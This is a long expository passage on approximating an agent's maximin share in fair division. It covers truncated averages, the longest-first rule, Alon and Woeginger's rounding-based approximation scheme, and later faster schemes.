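Suppose an agent divides items worth 100, 5, 4 and 3 into three bundles. The total is 112, so the first average is 37⅓. The item worth 100 exceeds this average, so she sets that item aside, which leaves items worth 12 for two bundles and an average of 6. The largest remaining item is worth 5, so she stops with T = 6. Her maximin share is 5, from the bundles {100}, {5} and {4, 3}. To reach 6 she would have to split 5, 4 and 3 into two groups worth 6 each, and no group of these numbers sums to 6.

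Setting aside an item worth more than the average does not change the share. In a maximin partition, the agent can move everything else in that item's bundle to another bundle. The other n − 1 bundles are still each worth at least the share, so the share of the smaller problem is no lower than the original one. It is also no higher. The average falls when the large item leaves, so the smaller problem's share is below the value of that item, and putting the item back in a bundle of its own gives n bundles each worth at least the smaller problem's share. Each round of the procedure therefore replaces the problem with a smaller one that has the same share, and the last average is an upper bound on that share.

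The procedure sets aside at most n − 1 items, because when one bundle remains, the average is the total value of the remaining items, and no item can exceed that. When it sets aside n − 1 items, T equals the share, as in the example with items worth 1 and K. Alon and colleagues also set aside items worth exactly the average, which gives the same T because removing such an item along with its bundle leaves the average unchanged.

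### At most twice the share

The truncated average T is at most twice the share. When the procedure stops, w bundles remain, and the remaining items are worth wT in total, with none worth more than T. The items the agent set aside are each worth more than T, so it is enough to show that she can divide the remaining items into w bundles worth at least T/2 each.

She can start from any partition. If some bundle is worth less than T/2, another must be worth more than T, because the average is T, and that bundle must contain at least two items. She moves its least valuable item to the bundle worth less than T/2. That item is worth at most half of the larger bundle, which therefore keeps more than T/2. She repeats this as long as any bundle is worth less than T/2. A bundle below T/2 never loses an item, and there are only m items, so it reaches T/2 after receiving at most m of them. Once a bundle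 has reached T/2 it never falls below it again, so the process ends with every bundle worth at least T/2.

Skutella and Verschae use the same move in a proof by contradiction, starting from an optimal schedule. Either way, the result is

T/2 ≤ MMS ≤ T.

### The truncated proportional share

Researchers in fair division reached the same number independently. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, were designing lotteries over allocations that would be fair on average and also tolerable for everyone whichever allocation was drawn. They wanted a benchmark at least as demanding as the maximin share but easy to compute. Their truncated proportional share is the largest number t for which

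(1/n) · sum of min{v(j), t} over all items j = t.

If the agent caps the value of every item at t, her proportional share of the capped items is t. For example, with three bundles and items worth 100, 5, 4 and 3, a cap of 6 gives a total value of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18, and a third of this is 6.

To see that t always equals T, suppose the procedure set aside k items. Each was worth more than the average when it was set aside, and the average only fell afterwards, so each is worth more than T. The remaining items are worth at most T each and (n − k)T in total. Capping at T therefore gives a sum of kT + (n − k)T = nT, which satisfies the equation. With a higher cap t, the sum is at most kt + (n − k)T, which is less than nt because k < n, so no number larger than T satisfies the equation.

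*Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021), by the same three researchers, describes a continuous version that lowers a cap on item values until no item's capped value exceeds the proportional share of the capped total. It also extends the definition to agents with unequal claims by replacing 1/n with each agent's entitlement.

The paper also defines a sharper upper bound, the AnyPrice share. An adversary sets item prices that sum to 1, and the agent buys the best bundle she can afford with a budget of 1/n. Her AnyPrice share is the value she can secure whatever the prices are. It is at least her maximin share, because the n bundles of a maximin partition cost 1 in total and so one of them costs at most 1/n. Babaioff and colleagues prove that for additive valuations it is also at most T. With items worth 100, 5, 4 and 3, the adversary can charge 0.37 for the first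 and 0.21 for each of the others. An agent with a budget of one third can then afford only one of the three small items, so her AnyPrice share is 5, which equals her maximin share, whereas T is 6.

The two are not always equal. The AnyPrice share is only weakly NP-hard to compute and has an FPTAS, which the maximin share lacks unless P = NP. For most purposes T is the more convenient bound, since it needs only a sort and at most n divisions.

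### The longest-first rule

Any partition of the items gives a lower bound on the agent's maximin share, equal to the value of its worst bundle. It also gives her a way to divide the items, which the upper bounds above do not. The longest-first rule, which is exact for factored valuations, quickly finds a good partition. Known in scheduling as LPT (longest processing time), it sorts the items from most to least valuable and adds each in turn to the bundle with the lowest total value. With three bundles and items worth 100, 5, 4 and 3, it produces {100}, {5} and {4, 3}, which is optimal.

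Two examples in Walter (2010), *Comparing the Minimum Completion Times of Two Longest-First Scheduling-Heuristics*, show that both halves of the rule matter. Suppose there are n − 1 items worth n each and n items worth 1 each. The share is n, because the small items together make one bundle. If the agent hands out the small items first, every bundle gets one of them, the large items go to n − 1 of the bundles, and the last is left with 1. Sorting the items first avoids this. But sorting them and then dealing them out in rounds, one per bundle per round, can do almost as badly. With n − 1 items worth dn and dn items worth 1, the share is dn but the worst bundle gets only d + 1, and the ratio of the worst bundle to the share approaches 1/n as d grows.

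With both halves in place, the loss is modest. Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston proved that the longest-first rule always attains at least 3/4 of the best possible smallest load. Csirik, Kellerer and Woeginger then found the exact ratio for each number of machines in *The exact LPT-bound for maximizing the minimum completion time* (1992). With n bundles, as Walter states the formula, the worst bundle is worth at least

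(3n − 1)/(4n − 2)

times the share. The ratio is 5/6 for two bundles and falls towards 3/4 as n grows. The earlier example with values 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 is thus as bad as two bundles can be. Similar lists attain the bound with three and four.

| Bundles | Items | Longest-first rule | Best partition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 7 | {3, 3}, {2, 2, 2}: 6 each | 5/6 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8, 11, 11 | {5, 5}, {4, 3, 3}, {4, 3, 3}: 10 each | 8/10 |
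| 4 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 11, 15, 15, 15 | {7, 7}, {6, 4, 4}, {6, 4, 4}, {5, 5, 4}: 14 each | 11/14 |

In every row, the rule fills all the bundles to the same level and then has n − 1 items left. Each goes to a different bundle, so one bundle stays at that level. A better partition would put the two largest items together, but the rule places them in different bundles at the start and never moves an item afterwards.

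The ratio compares the result with a share the agent doesn't know. She can also compare it with T, which she does know, by adapting an argument that Babaioff and colleagues use for allocations. Let s be the value of the worst bundle when the rule finishes. Any bundle with two or more items was the poorest just before its last item arrived, so without that item it is worth at most s. The last item is worth no more than the ones before it, so the whole bundle is worth at most 2s. Now remove every bundle, other than the worst, that holds a single item. If r bundles remain, they are worth at most s + 2s(r − 1) in total, an average of at most (2 − 1/r)s. Removing one item along with one bundle never lowers the truncated average, because an item capped at T contributes at most T to the sum. It follows that

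T ≤ (2 − 1/n) · s.

Since the share is at least s, this also sharpens the factor of 2 proved above. With two bundles, for example, T is at most 1.5 times the share. The bound is tight for every n. If there are 2n − 1 items worth 1 each, some bundle gets at most one of them, so the share is 1, while T is (2n − 1)/n.

The longest-first partition is also an equilibrium in the sense used earlier: no job gains by moving to another machine. Other equilibria can be much worse. Gálvez, Soto and Verschae (2016), in *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration*, cite a tight bound of 1.7 on the ratio of the largest possible minimum load to the minimum load in an equilibrium, so some equilibria give only about 59 per cent of the share.

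### What the bounds are good for

Sometimes the two bounds determine the share exactly. Babaioff and colleagues illustrate their definition with items worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and four agents. The first average is 5, so the procedure removes the item worth 6. The next average is 14/3, so it removes the item worth 5 and then stops at T = 4.5. Since all the values are integers, the share is at most 4. The longest-first rule gives {6}, {5}, {4} and {3, 2}, whose worst bundle is worth 4, so the share is exactly 4. For the six items worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6, the rule gives 15 and T is 16⅓, so the share is either 15 or 16.

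When a gap remains between the bounds, an algorithm that can test a guess g only needs to try values between the longest-first value and T. The method described earlier for a fixed number of bundles started from an estimate that could be off by a factor of n. With ten bundles and ε = 0.05, it had 180 steps between 1 and 10 to search, which takes about eight tests. An interval whose ends differ by a factor of 2 has only 20 such steps, which takes about five. The tighter interval saves only about three tests because binary search is already fast.

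The bounds matter more for deciding how coarsely an approximation scheme can round. Because T is at most twice the share, rounding that changes the value of every bundle by at most 0.05T loses at most a tenth of the share. The plain average gives no such guarantee. For items worth 100, 5, 4 and 3, five per cent of the average is almost 1.9, which is more than a third of the share.

T also limits how many sizeable items a bundle has to hold. Alon and colleagues prove that, once the very large items are gone, some optimal partition has every bundle worth between T/2 and 2T. The upper limit holds because moving any item from a bundle worth more than 2T to the poorest bundle leaves more than T behind, so the minimum bundle value does not fall. A bundle worth at most 2T holds at most twenty items worth T/10 or more. The approximation scheme depends on this limit because, once the values have been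 rounded, there are only a bounded number of ways to fill a bundle.

Gálvez and colleagues instead use the longest-first rule to find a number between the optimum and twice the optimum, and they classify jobs as small, big or huge by comparison with that number. Their jobs arrive one at a time, so the number has to stay reasonably steady as the list changes. T can jump sharply after a single arrival. With two machines and jobs of length 1 and K, T is 1, and the arrival of a job of length K − 1 raises it to K. Skutella and Verschae prove that T can jump by more than a factor of 2 after one arrival only if the procedure had been left with a single machine, and in that case the problem before the arrival was easy to solve exactly.

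## The approximation scheme, step by step

The longest-first rule is fast, but it can lose almost a quarter of the share, and giving it more time doesn't improve the result. An approximation scheme lets the agent choose the precision. Gerhard Woeginger gave the first one for max-min scheduling in *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for maximizing the minimum machine completion time* (1997). According to its abstract, every previously known algorithm had a worst-case ratio that stayed a fixed distance below one. For m items and n bundles, Woeginger's scheme takes time proportional to c_ε · m log n, where c_ε depends only on the precision ε. Researchers in fair division still use the scheme unchanged. For example, the allocation policy in *An Order-Optimal Square-Root Bound for Online Maximin Share Allocation with Known Types* (2026) starts from partitions that the scheme produces, in which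 every bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times an agent's share.

Alon, Woeginger and colleagues published a construction that works for a class of scheduling goals, including maximising the smallest load. They prove the error bound in detail for goals that minimise a sum over the machines and leave the max-min proof, which takes only a few lines, to the reader.

In *Approximation Schemes*, Schuurman and Woeginger describe the general three-stage recipe: simplify the problem, solve the simplified problem exactly, and translate the solution back. They warn that a problem simplified too little is still NP-hard, while the solution to one simplified too much reveals nothing about the original. In the construction of Alon and colleagues, a whole number λ sets this balance. A larger λ means finer rounding and more computation.

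### Why the small items cannot wait

Dividing the big items first and adding the small ones afterwards works for minimizing makespan, and Hochbaum and Shmoys based their approximation scheme on it, but it fails for maximizing the smallest load. In this method, the agent divides the big items as well as possible, which is feasible when there are few of them or they have few distinct values. She then adds the small items one at a time to whichever bundle has the lowest total value.

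When the six items worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6 are divided into three bundles, their maximin share is 15, and only the partition {13, 6}, {9, 6}, {9, 6} attains it. If the agent then adds tiny items worth 5 in total, they go to the two bundles worth 15 and raise each to 17.5. If the agent starts from {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} instead, all the tiny items join the 13 and every bundle is worth 18. This is the maximin share, since it equals the average bundle value. Partitioning the big items optimally before adding the tiny ones therefore loses 1/36 of the maximin share, whether there are a hundred tiny items or a billion.

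Alon and colleagues give this instance for a different goal, minimising the sum of the squared loads. For that goal, the obvious method cannot get below 973.5, while the optimum is 972.

The trouble is that the bundle {13, 6} is already worth more than 18 before the agent pours in anything, and its surplus cannot help the other two bundles. Which partition of the big items is better depends on how much small material will follow:

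| Total value of the tiny items | Worst bundle starting from {13, 6}, {9, 6}, {9, 6} | Worst bundle starting from {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 19 | 19 |

When the small items total less than 4, the first partition is better. Between 4 and 8 the second is better, and from 8 upwards the small items can level all three bundles in either partition. An algorithm therefore needs to know the total value of the small items to choose the right partition of the big ones.

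With two bundles, the obvious method works up to the size of one small item. Suppose the big items form bundles worth a ≤ b and the small items are worth s in total. After pouring, the poorer bundle is worth about a + s or half the total value of all items, whichever is smaller. Since half the total is fixed, making a as large as possible is right for every s. The method can fail only with three or more bundles, because a change that improves the poorest bundle can then also increase another bundle's surplus.

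The loss can exceed one part in 36, as an example from Skutella and Verschae shows. Items worth 5.7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 are divided into three bundles. The best partition is {5.7, 2}, {3, 3}, {2, 2, 2}, with a worst bundle of 6. Adding tiny items worth 1.3 in total to the two poorer bundles raises each to 6.65. The optimum is now 7, reached by making two bundles of {3, 2, 2} and putting all the tiny items with the 5.7, so the obvious method loses 5 per cent. Skutella and Verschae study items that arrive one at a time, where an algorithm may respond to each arrival by moving old items worth at most a constant multiple of the new one. If the arriving items are tiny enough, the algorithm can never move a big item, so no such algorithm can guarantee more than 19/20 of the optimum.

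So the small items have to be present, in some simplified form, when the agent decides where the big ones go.

### Setting aside the oversized items

The agent begins by setting aside the oversized items with the procedure for the truncated average, which Alon and colleagues call L. She also sets aside items worth exactly the average, so every remaining item is worth less than L. From now on n and m count only the bundles and items that remain. (If fewer than n of the original items have positive value, the share is zero and she can stop at once.)

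She needs this step because every rounding error in the scheme is a small multiple of L, which is at most twice the share.

Suppose she skipped this step with three bundles and items worth 1,000,000, 5, 4 and 3. The plain average is about 333,337. Even with λ = 70, which is enough for an error of 10 per cent, the scheme would treat every item worth less than about 4,762 as small, and would replace the items worth 5, 4 and 3 with a single package. The simplified problem would then have two items for three bundles, so every partition would attain its optimum of zero, including one that puts 5, 4 and 3 together and leaves a bundle empty. Her maximin share is 5. Once she sets aside the large item, the average for the remaining two bundles is 6, and the scheme treats 5, 4 and 3 as big items.

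The step also limits the bundle values the scheme has to consider, because some maximin partition of the remaining items has every bundle worth at least L/2 and less than 2L.

### Rounding the big items and packaging the small ones

The agent now picks λ and calls an item big if it is worth more than L/λ and small otherwise. She simplifies the two groups differently:

1. She rounds the value of each big item up to the next multiple of L/λ².
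2. She adds up the values of all the small items, rounds the sum S up to the next multiple of L/λ, and replaces the small items by that many identical packages worth L/λ each.

In units of L/λ², a package is worth λ and each big item, after rounding, is worth a whole number from λ to λ², so at most λ² − λ + 1 different values remain, however many items there are.

In the example with the heap of tiny items, L is 18. With λ = 10, a unit is 0.18 and a package is worth 1.8. The item worth 13 is a little over 72 units and rounds up to 73. Each item worth 9 is exactly 50 units, and each item worth 6 rounds up to 34. The heap, worth 5, becomes three packages worth 5.4 in total.

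The agent could not treat the small items like the big ones. If the heap consisted of a thousand items worth 0.005 each, rounding each one up to a unit would raise their total from 5 to 180, ten times the average bundle. She also could not leave them out, as the table showed. Schuurman and Woeginger compare small items to sand, because the exact size of the grains does not matter but the sand has to fit somewhere. Packaging rounds the heap once instead of rounding each item, so the total grows by less than one package.

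The unit has to be much smaller than a package because a bundle can contain many big items, and their rounding errors add up. Each big item is worth more than L/λ and a bundle is worth less than 2L, so a bundle holds fewer than 2λ of them. With a unit of L/λ², rounding raises the value of such a bundle by less than 2L/λ, which shrinks as λ grows. With a unit of L/λ, the increase could approach 2L however large λ is, which would make the rounded values useless. The smaller unit also limits the relative error on each big item. The item is worth more than λ units, so rounding it up by less than one unit raises its value by a factor of less than 1 + 1/λ.

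### Configurations

Items with the same rounded value are interchangeable, so the agent only needs to know how many of each value go into a bundle. A configuration is the list of these counts for one bundle. In the example with λ = 10, the rounded values are 73, 50, 34 and 10 units, where 10 is the value of a package. In this order, (1, 0, 0, 3) describes a bundle with the item worth 13 and all three packages. The bundle {9, 9} has the configuration (0, 2, 0, 0) and {6, 6, 6} has (0, 0, 3, 0).

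The number of configurations to consider does not depend on n or m. Rounding raises the average bundle value from L to at most (1 + 2/λ)L, and no rounded item is worth more than L. The limit of twice the average therefore still applies, so some best partition of the rounded items has no bundle worth (2 + 4/λ)L or more. Each rounded item is worth at least L/λ, so a bundle in this partition holds fewer than 2λ + 4 items, and each item has one of at most λ² − λ + 1 values. Alon and colleagues ignore the slight increase in the average. They count at most 2λ items per bundle and bound the number of configurations by λ^(4λ). Correcting for the increase makes the exponent a little larger, but it still depends only on λ.

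Without the upper limit on bundle values, a configuration could contain up to m items, and the number of configurations would grow with m. The faster method below would then fail because it needs a constant number of variables, though a dynamic program would still work.

### Solving the rounded problem

Alon and colleagues give two ways to find the best partition of the rounded items. The simpler one extends the dynamic program for agents with only two different item values. F(j, v) is again the best worst bundle when the items go into j bundles, but a list v of counts replaces the two counts x and y, and a configuration u describes the bundle to be filled:

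F(j, v) = max over u of min { value(u), F(j − 1, v − u) }.

The example has one item of 73 units, two of 50, three of 34 and three packages, so the number of lists v is 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 96. In general, each of the λ² − λ + 1 values contributes a factor of at most m + 1, so the table has at most (m + 1)^(λ² − λ + 1) lists for each number of bundles. This bound is polynomial in m for fixed λ, but the exponent is 91 when λ = 10.

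The other way describes the whole partition at once. For each configuration u, let x_u be the number of bundles with that configuration. A partition of the rounded items is a choice of non-negative whole numbers x_u such that

- the x_u add up to n, and
- for every rounded value, the bundles together contain exactly as many items of that value as there are.

This is an integer program, a system of linear conditions on whole-number variables. Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but Hendrik Lenstra published an algorithm in 1983 whose running time is exponential only in the number of variables and polynomial in the number of digits of the coefficients. Here there is one variable per configuration, and the number of configurations is constant for fixed λ. The numbers of items and bundles appear only as coefficients, and doubling the number of items adds about one binary digit to them. For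 fixed λ, reading and rounding the items therefore takes most of the time when m is large, and the whole scheme runs in time linear in m.

The integer program must also make the worst bundle as valuable as possible. One way to do this is to guess a threshold t, delete every configuration worth less than t, and check whether the remaining ones admit a solution. Few thresholds are possible, because every value is a whole number of units and the optimal value of the worst bundle lies between λ²/2 and λ² + 2λ units. With λ = 10, the thresholds run from 50 to 120, and binary search needs at most seven checks.

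Skutella and Verschae express the goal in a single program. They sort the configurations from least to most valuable and look for a partition that uses the first as few times as possible, then the second, and so on. Such a partition also maximizes the value of the worst bundle, because any partition with a better worst bundle would avoid the least valuable configurations altogether. To encode this order in one linear objective, they give each configuration a weight n + 1 times that of the next one in the list. Using a configuration one more time then raises the objective by more than any choice among the more valuable configurations can lower it. The number of bundles with each configuration is the same in every optimal partition. When a new item of substantial value arrives, only a number of bundles that depends on ε and not on n has to be repacked.

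### Going back to the original items

The agent now converts the best partition of the rounded items into a partition of the original ones. She first replaces each rounded big item with its original. Rounding raised each value by a factor of less than (λ + 1)/λ, so the original big items in a bundle are worth at least λ/(λ + 1) of their rounded total.

Next she replaces the packages with small items, in two passes. In the first pass, she adds small items to each bundle that held p packages until these items are worth more than p − 2 packages. Bundles that held at most one package get none in this pass. A small item is worth at most one package, so a bundle that receives any ends the pass with small items worth at most p − 1 packages. In the second pass, she hands out the remaining small items.

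The first pass must not run out of small items. If k bundles held packages, it uses small items worth at most the total value of the packages minus k packages. Because S was rounded up to the next multiple, the small items fall short of the packages' total value by less than one package, so there are enough whenever k is at least one. Alon and colleagues' printed proof subtracts one package for every bundle, including those that held none, which can understate the total needed. Summing only over the bundles that held packages, as here, repairs the proof and leaves the result unchanged.

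Their second pass keeps every bundle below a ceiling of p + 1 packages' worth of small items, which matters when the goal is to limit the largest load. Maximizing the smallest load requires no ceiling, because extra items never make a bundle worse, so it makes sense to give each leftover item to the bundle with the lowest value.

Skutella and Verschae drop the first pass and give every small item to the least valuable bundle from the start. For a given placement of the big items, this comes within the value of one package of the best possible result. Let w be the final value of the least valuable bundle. Every bundle that received a small item was the least valuable just before its last one arrived, so it is worth at most w + L/λ. Raising every bundle above w + L/λ would therefore take more total value in small items than there is.

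Like the obvious method, this places the big items first and the small ones afterwards. But the agent chose where to put the big items with the packages included in the problem, so the partition already leaves about the right amount of room for the small items.

### How much of the share the scheme can lose

Let MMS be the maximin share, and let R be the value of the worst bundle in the best partition of the rounded items. We need only two comparisons between MMS and R, one in each direction.

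The first shows that rounding cannot make the problem look much worse than it is. Take a maximin partition of the original items whose bundles are all worth less than 2L and round up the big items, which lowers no bundle. Then replace the small items in each bundle by a whole number of packages, using their value in packages rounded either down or up. Rounding down everywhere would use at most as many packages as exist, and rounding up everywhere would use at least as many, so some mixture uses exactly the right number. Each bundle loses less than one package, which is worth L/λ. The best partition of the rounded items is at least as good as this one, so

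R ≥ MMS − L/λ.

The second comparison covers the way back. The worst bundle of the final partition, with value W, loses at most a factor of λ/(λ + 1) on its big items and at most two packages on its small ones:

W ≥ λ/(λ + 1) · R − 2L/λ.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

W ≥ MMS − MMS/(λ + 1) − L/(λ + 1) − 2L/λ.

Since L is at most 2 · MMS, the agent can replace L by 2 · MMS in the terms she subtracts:

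W ≥ (1 − 3/(λ + 1) − 4/λ) · MMS ≥ (1 − 7/λ) · MMS.

The bundles she set aside at the start also satisfy this bound, because each contains an item worth at least L, and L is at least the share. Choosing λ = 7/ε, rounded up, therefore limits the loss to at most a fraction ε. This gives λ = 70 for an error of 10 per cent and λ = 700 for 1 per cent.

Rounding the big items contributes 1 to the 7 in the bound, replacing small items with packages contributes 2, and replacing packages with small items contributes 4. The 2 and the 4 each include the factor of 2 between L and the share. When most of the value lies in small items, the share is close to L, and the same calculation gives nearly 1 − 4/λ.

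A more careful first pass lowers the 7 in the bound to 5. The agent visits the bundles that held packages in turn, adding small items to a bundle that held p packages until they are worth at least p − 1 packages. Since a small item is worth at most one package, this uses less than p packages' worth. The bundles already visited have therefore used no more than the packages they held. Since the small items fall short of the packages' total by less than one package, enough remains for the current bundle to reach p − 1. Each bundle now loses at most one package instead of two when small items replace the packages, so the bound becomes 1 − 5/λ, and an error of 10 per cent needs only λ = 50.

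The constant matters in practice because λ appears in exponents. With a constant of 7, the guarantee is better than the longest-first rule's three quarters only when λ exceeds 28.

### The example at three levels of rounding

The heap example illustrates the effect of the choice of λ. The items are worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6, the heap is worth 5, and L and the share are both 18.

| λ | Unit | Big items, in units | Packages, in units | Best partition of the rounded items | Worst bundle after conversion |
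|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.125 | 12, 8, 8, 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4 | {12, 6}, {8, 6, 4}, {8, 6, 4} | 17.5 |
| 9 | 0.222 | 59, 41, 41, 27, 27, 27 | 9, 9, 9 | {59, 9, 9, 9}, {41, 41}, {27, 27, 27} or {59, 27}, {41, 41}, {27, 27, 9, 9, 9} | 18 or 17 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 73, 50, 50, 34, 34, 34 | 10, 10, 10 | {73, 10, 10, 10}, {50, 50}, {34, 34, 34} | 18 |

With λ = 4, a package is worth 4.5, so the heap becomes two packages worth 9, almost twice its real value. The heap is large enough that the two partitions of the big items would be equally good if the agent could divide it freely, but packages cannot be split, and the rounded values happen to favour the wrong partition. The rounded items add up to 54 units, and only the partition {12, 6}, {8, 6, 4}, {8, 6, 4} gives every bundle exactly 18 units, or 20.25 in the original scale. With the real items, the agent can then do no better than share the heap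 equally between the two bundles {9, 6}, which brings her to 17.5, the same result as the obvious method. With the published second pass, she might even put the whole heap into one of these bundles, since the bundle's ceiling is two packages, and leave the other at 15.

None of this contradicts the error bound. For λ = 4, 1 − 7/λ is negative and the bound promises nothing.

With λ = 10, the heap becomes three packages worth 5.4 in total, close to its real value. All the items together are worth 305 units, so if each of the three bundles is worth at least 100, none can be worth more than 105. The bundle with the 73 must then hold all three packages and nothing else, because adding a 34 brings it to 107 and adding only two packages brings it to 93. The other items must form {50, 50} and {34, 34, 34}, because any other split leaves one bundle below 100. The three bundles are worth 103, 100 and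 102 units, so the rounded optimum is 100 units, or 18, and only this partition attains it. In the original values, putting the heap with the 13 gives three bundles worth 18 each.

Finer rounding steadily improves the guarantee, but it does not always give a better result on a particular list, as the row for λ = 9 shows. Three packages of 9 units equal one item of 27 units, so the heap and an item worth 6 have the same size in the rounded problem, and two partitions tie at 81 units. If the solver returns {59, 27}, {41, 41}, {27, 27, 9, 9, 9}, the real bundles are {13, 6}, {9, 9} and {6, 6} with the heap. The last is worth 17, less than the obvious method gives.

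The scheme also does much better here than its guarantee. With λ = 10 the guarantee is 30 per cent of the share, and the scheme finds all of it. With λ = 70 the guarantee is at least 16.2, and the scheme again finds 18. The guarantee exceeds the obvious method's 17.5 only when λ is above 252, because 17.5 is within one part in 36 of the share. On a list this short, the agent could find the share exactly by other means. The scheme is useful when there are many items and bundles, and when a fixed loss such as the longest-first rule's is too much.

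### Other ways to round

The four steps can be done in more than one way. Skutella and Verschae round big values down to powers of 1 + ε instead of up to multiples of a fixed unit. This keeps the relative error about the same for items of every size, whereas a fixed unit is finer than necessary for the largest ones. Between L/10 and L there are about 25 powers of 1.1, compared with 91 multiples of L/100, and fewer values mean fewer configurations. They also round the number of packages down instead of up, and give the proof for the smallest load itself, with a total loss proportional to ε. Schuurman and Woeginger note, for makespan, that the direction of rounding usually affects only the constants, as long as the inequalities are adjusted to match.

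Epstein and Sgall, in *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Uniformly Related and Identical Parallel Machines*, keep the rounded values and the packages, which they credit to Alon and colleagues, but choose the unit separately for each machine. This lets the method handle machines that run at different speeds, where no single average describes all the loads. They fill the machines in order of increasing total work. For each machine they use a power of two, w, that is at most about twice its load, and round its larger jobs up to multiples of a small fixed fraction of w. They then build a network in which each point is a possible set of jobs used so far, in rounded form, and each step fills one more machine. A best schedule is a best path through this network. The running time is polynomial for each fixed precision, but the exponent grows as the precision improves. Alon and colleagues achieve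 linear time on identical machines, and Epstein and Sgall leave open whether this is also possible for machines of different speeds.

The construction also covers goals other than the smallest load. Alon and colleagues require that a small relative change in a machine's load cause only a small relative change in its contribution to the goal. The smallest load satisfies this condition because each machine's contribution is its load. The condition fails if each machine with load C contributes 2^C and the goal is to minimise the sum. Take integers from a Partition instance with total 2Z, multiply them by a large number a, and schedule them on two machines. An even split gives a sum of 2 · 2^(aZ). If no even split exists, one machine has load at least a(Z + 1), and the sum is at least 2^(a − 1) times as large. An algorithm with any finite guarantee could distinguish these cases once a is large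 enough, so none can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

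## What precision costs

For fixed λ, the approximation scheme runs in time proportional to the number of items, but the constant factor is enormous. An error of 10 per cent requires λ = 70, for which Alon and colleagues' bound on the number of configurations, λ^(4λ), is 70²⁸⁰, or about 10⁵¹⁶. The sharper conversion step requires λ = 50, which lowers the bound to about 10³⁴⁰.

These bounds are loose, but the true number of configurations is also too large to be practical. With λ = 70, an item has one of 4,831 rounded values, and a bundle may hold up to about 9,800 units. Bundles of exactly 55 items already account for more than 10⁶¹ configurations. Each configuration is a variable in the integer program, and Lenstra's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of variables. When there are few items, most configurations never occur, because sixty items have only 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁸.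 Even so, with sixty items and ten bundles, listing all the partitions, of which there are about 3 × 10⁵³, would be faster than running an algorithm whose time is exponential in 10¹⁸.

### Bringing the exponent down

Solving the rounded problem by dynamic programming gives only a PTAS, and with λ = 70 the running-time bound raises the number of items to the power 4,831. Integer programming in a fixed number of variables removes ε from that exponent and yields an EPTAS, but it introduces a factor that is doubly exponential in 1/ε. Epstein and Levin (2012), in *An efficient polynomial time approximation scheme for load balancing*, mention this conversion for makespan and note that the max-min goal also has both a PTAS and an EPTAS on identical machines.

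Later schemes shrink this factor by using the fact that a good solution needs few different configurations. If a solution uses s configurations, they have 2ˢ subsets, and each subset contains a certain number of items of each rounded size. When s is large, there are more subsets than possible lists of these numbers, so two subsets must have the same number of bundles and the same number of items of each rounded size. After dropping the configurations the two subsets share, the agent can replace bundles from one group with bundles from the other until some configuration is no longer used. Friedrich Eisenbrand and Gennady Shmonin proved the resulting bound on the number of configurations, which is on the order of (1/ε) log²(1/ε) for rounded scheduling problems.

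An algorithm can then try every choice of that many configurations and solve a small integer program for each. There are about 2^((1/ε) log(1/ε)) configurations, so there are roughly 2^((1/ε)² log³(1/ε)) choices. Klaus Jansen obtained a scheme with this running time, up to a constant in the exponent.

Jansen, Klein and Verschae (2018), in *Closing the Gap for Makespan Scheduling via Sparsification Techniques*, removed one of the two factors of 1/ε by narrowing the set of configurations to choose from. If two bundles each contain items worth 3, 4, 5 and 6, the agent can regroup the eight items as {3, 3, 6, 6} and {4, 4, 5, 5}, because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5. Both bundles are still worth 18, but each has two different item values instead of four. Such a regrouping always exists when two identical bundles contain enough different values. For example, five different values that add up to 18 have 32 subsets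 but only 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18, so two subsets must have the same total.

If the agent keeps regrouping, she reaches a solution in which every configuration used more than once is simple, meaning that it has at most about log T different sizes, where T here is the largest bundle value in rounded units. Only a limited number of bundles, independent of n, have complicated configurations, and a dynamic program handles those. There are only about 2^(log²(1/ε)) simple configurations. Choosing (1/ε) log²(1/ε) of them takes 2^((1/ε) log⁴(1/ε)) attempts, which explains the fourth power in the result. The running time is

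2^{O((1/ε) log⁴(1/ε))} + O(n log n),

where O(·) hides a constant factor and n is the number of jobs, as is usual in scheduling papers. In the notation of fair division the second term is O(m log m).

This result covers the maximin share because regrouping does not change the value of any bundle, including the worst. Jansen, Klein and Verschae state the same running time for maximising the smallest load, but they write out the proof only for objectives that minimise a sum and leave the adaptation to the reader.

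*An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores* gives an algorithm that assigns every agent chores costing at most 11/9 of her share if it is given the exact shares. With a relative error of up to 1/44 in each share, it can still guarantee 5/4. The paper estimates that computing the shares to this precision could take more than 2³⁹⁰⁰⁰ steps with the best job-scheduling scheme available at the time. The estimate presumably comes from the formula above with the hidden constant set to 1, since (1/ε) log⁴(1/ε) is about 39,100 for ε = 1/44. The paper avoids this computation by replacing the exact share with a bound that is quick to compute.

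Two later improvements use the fact that the configuration program has many variables but few constraints. It has one constraint for each rounded size and one for the number of bundles. Jansen and Rohwedder's algorithm, from *On Integer Programming, Discrepancy, and Convolution* (2018), splits a solution into two nearly equal halves, so it builds solutions for a long list from solutions for lists about half as long. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of jobs. For makespan, the algorithm takes 2^{O((1/ε) log²(1/ε))} steps plus time linear in the number of jobs.

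Berndt, Deppert and colleagues (2021) went further in *Load Balancing* by choosing rounded sizes that often add up to other rounded sizes. With ε = 1/6 and a target load of 1, their sizes include 7/36, 9/36 and 16/36, so a machine that holds jobs of sizes 7/36 and 9/36 can be recorded as holding one job of size 16/36. After all such mergers, a configuration contains at most 2 log(1/ε) jobs instead of up to 1/ε, and the exponent falls to (1/ε) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε).

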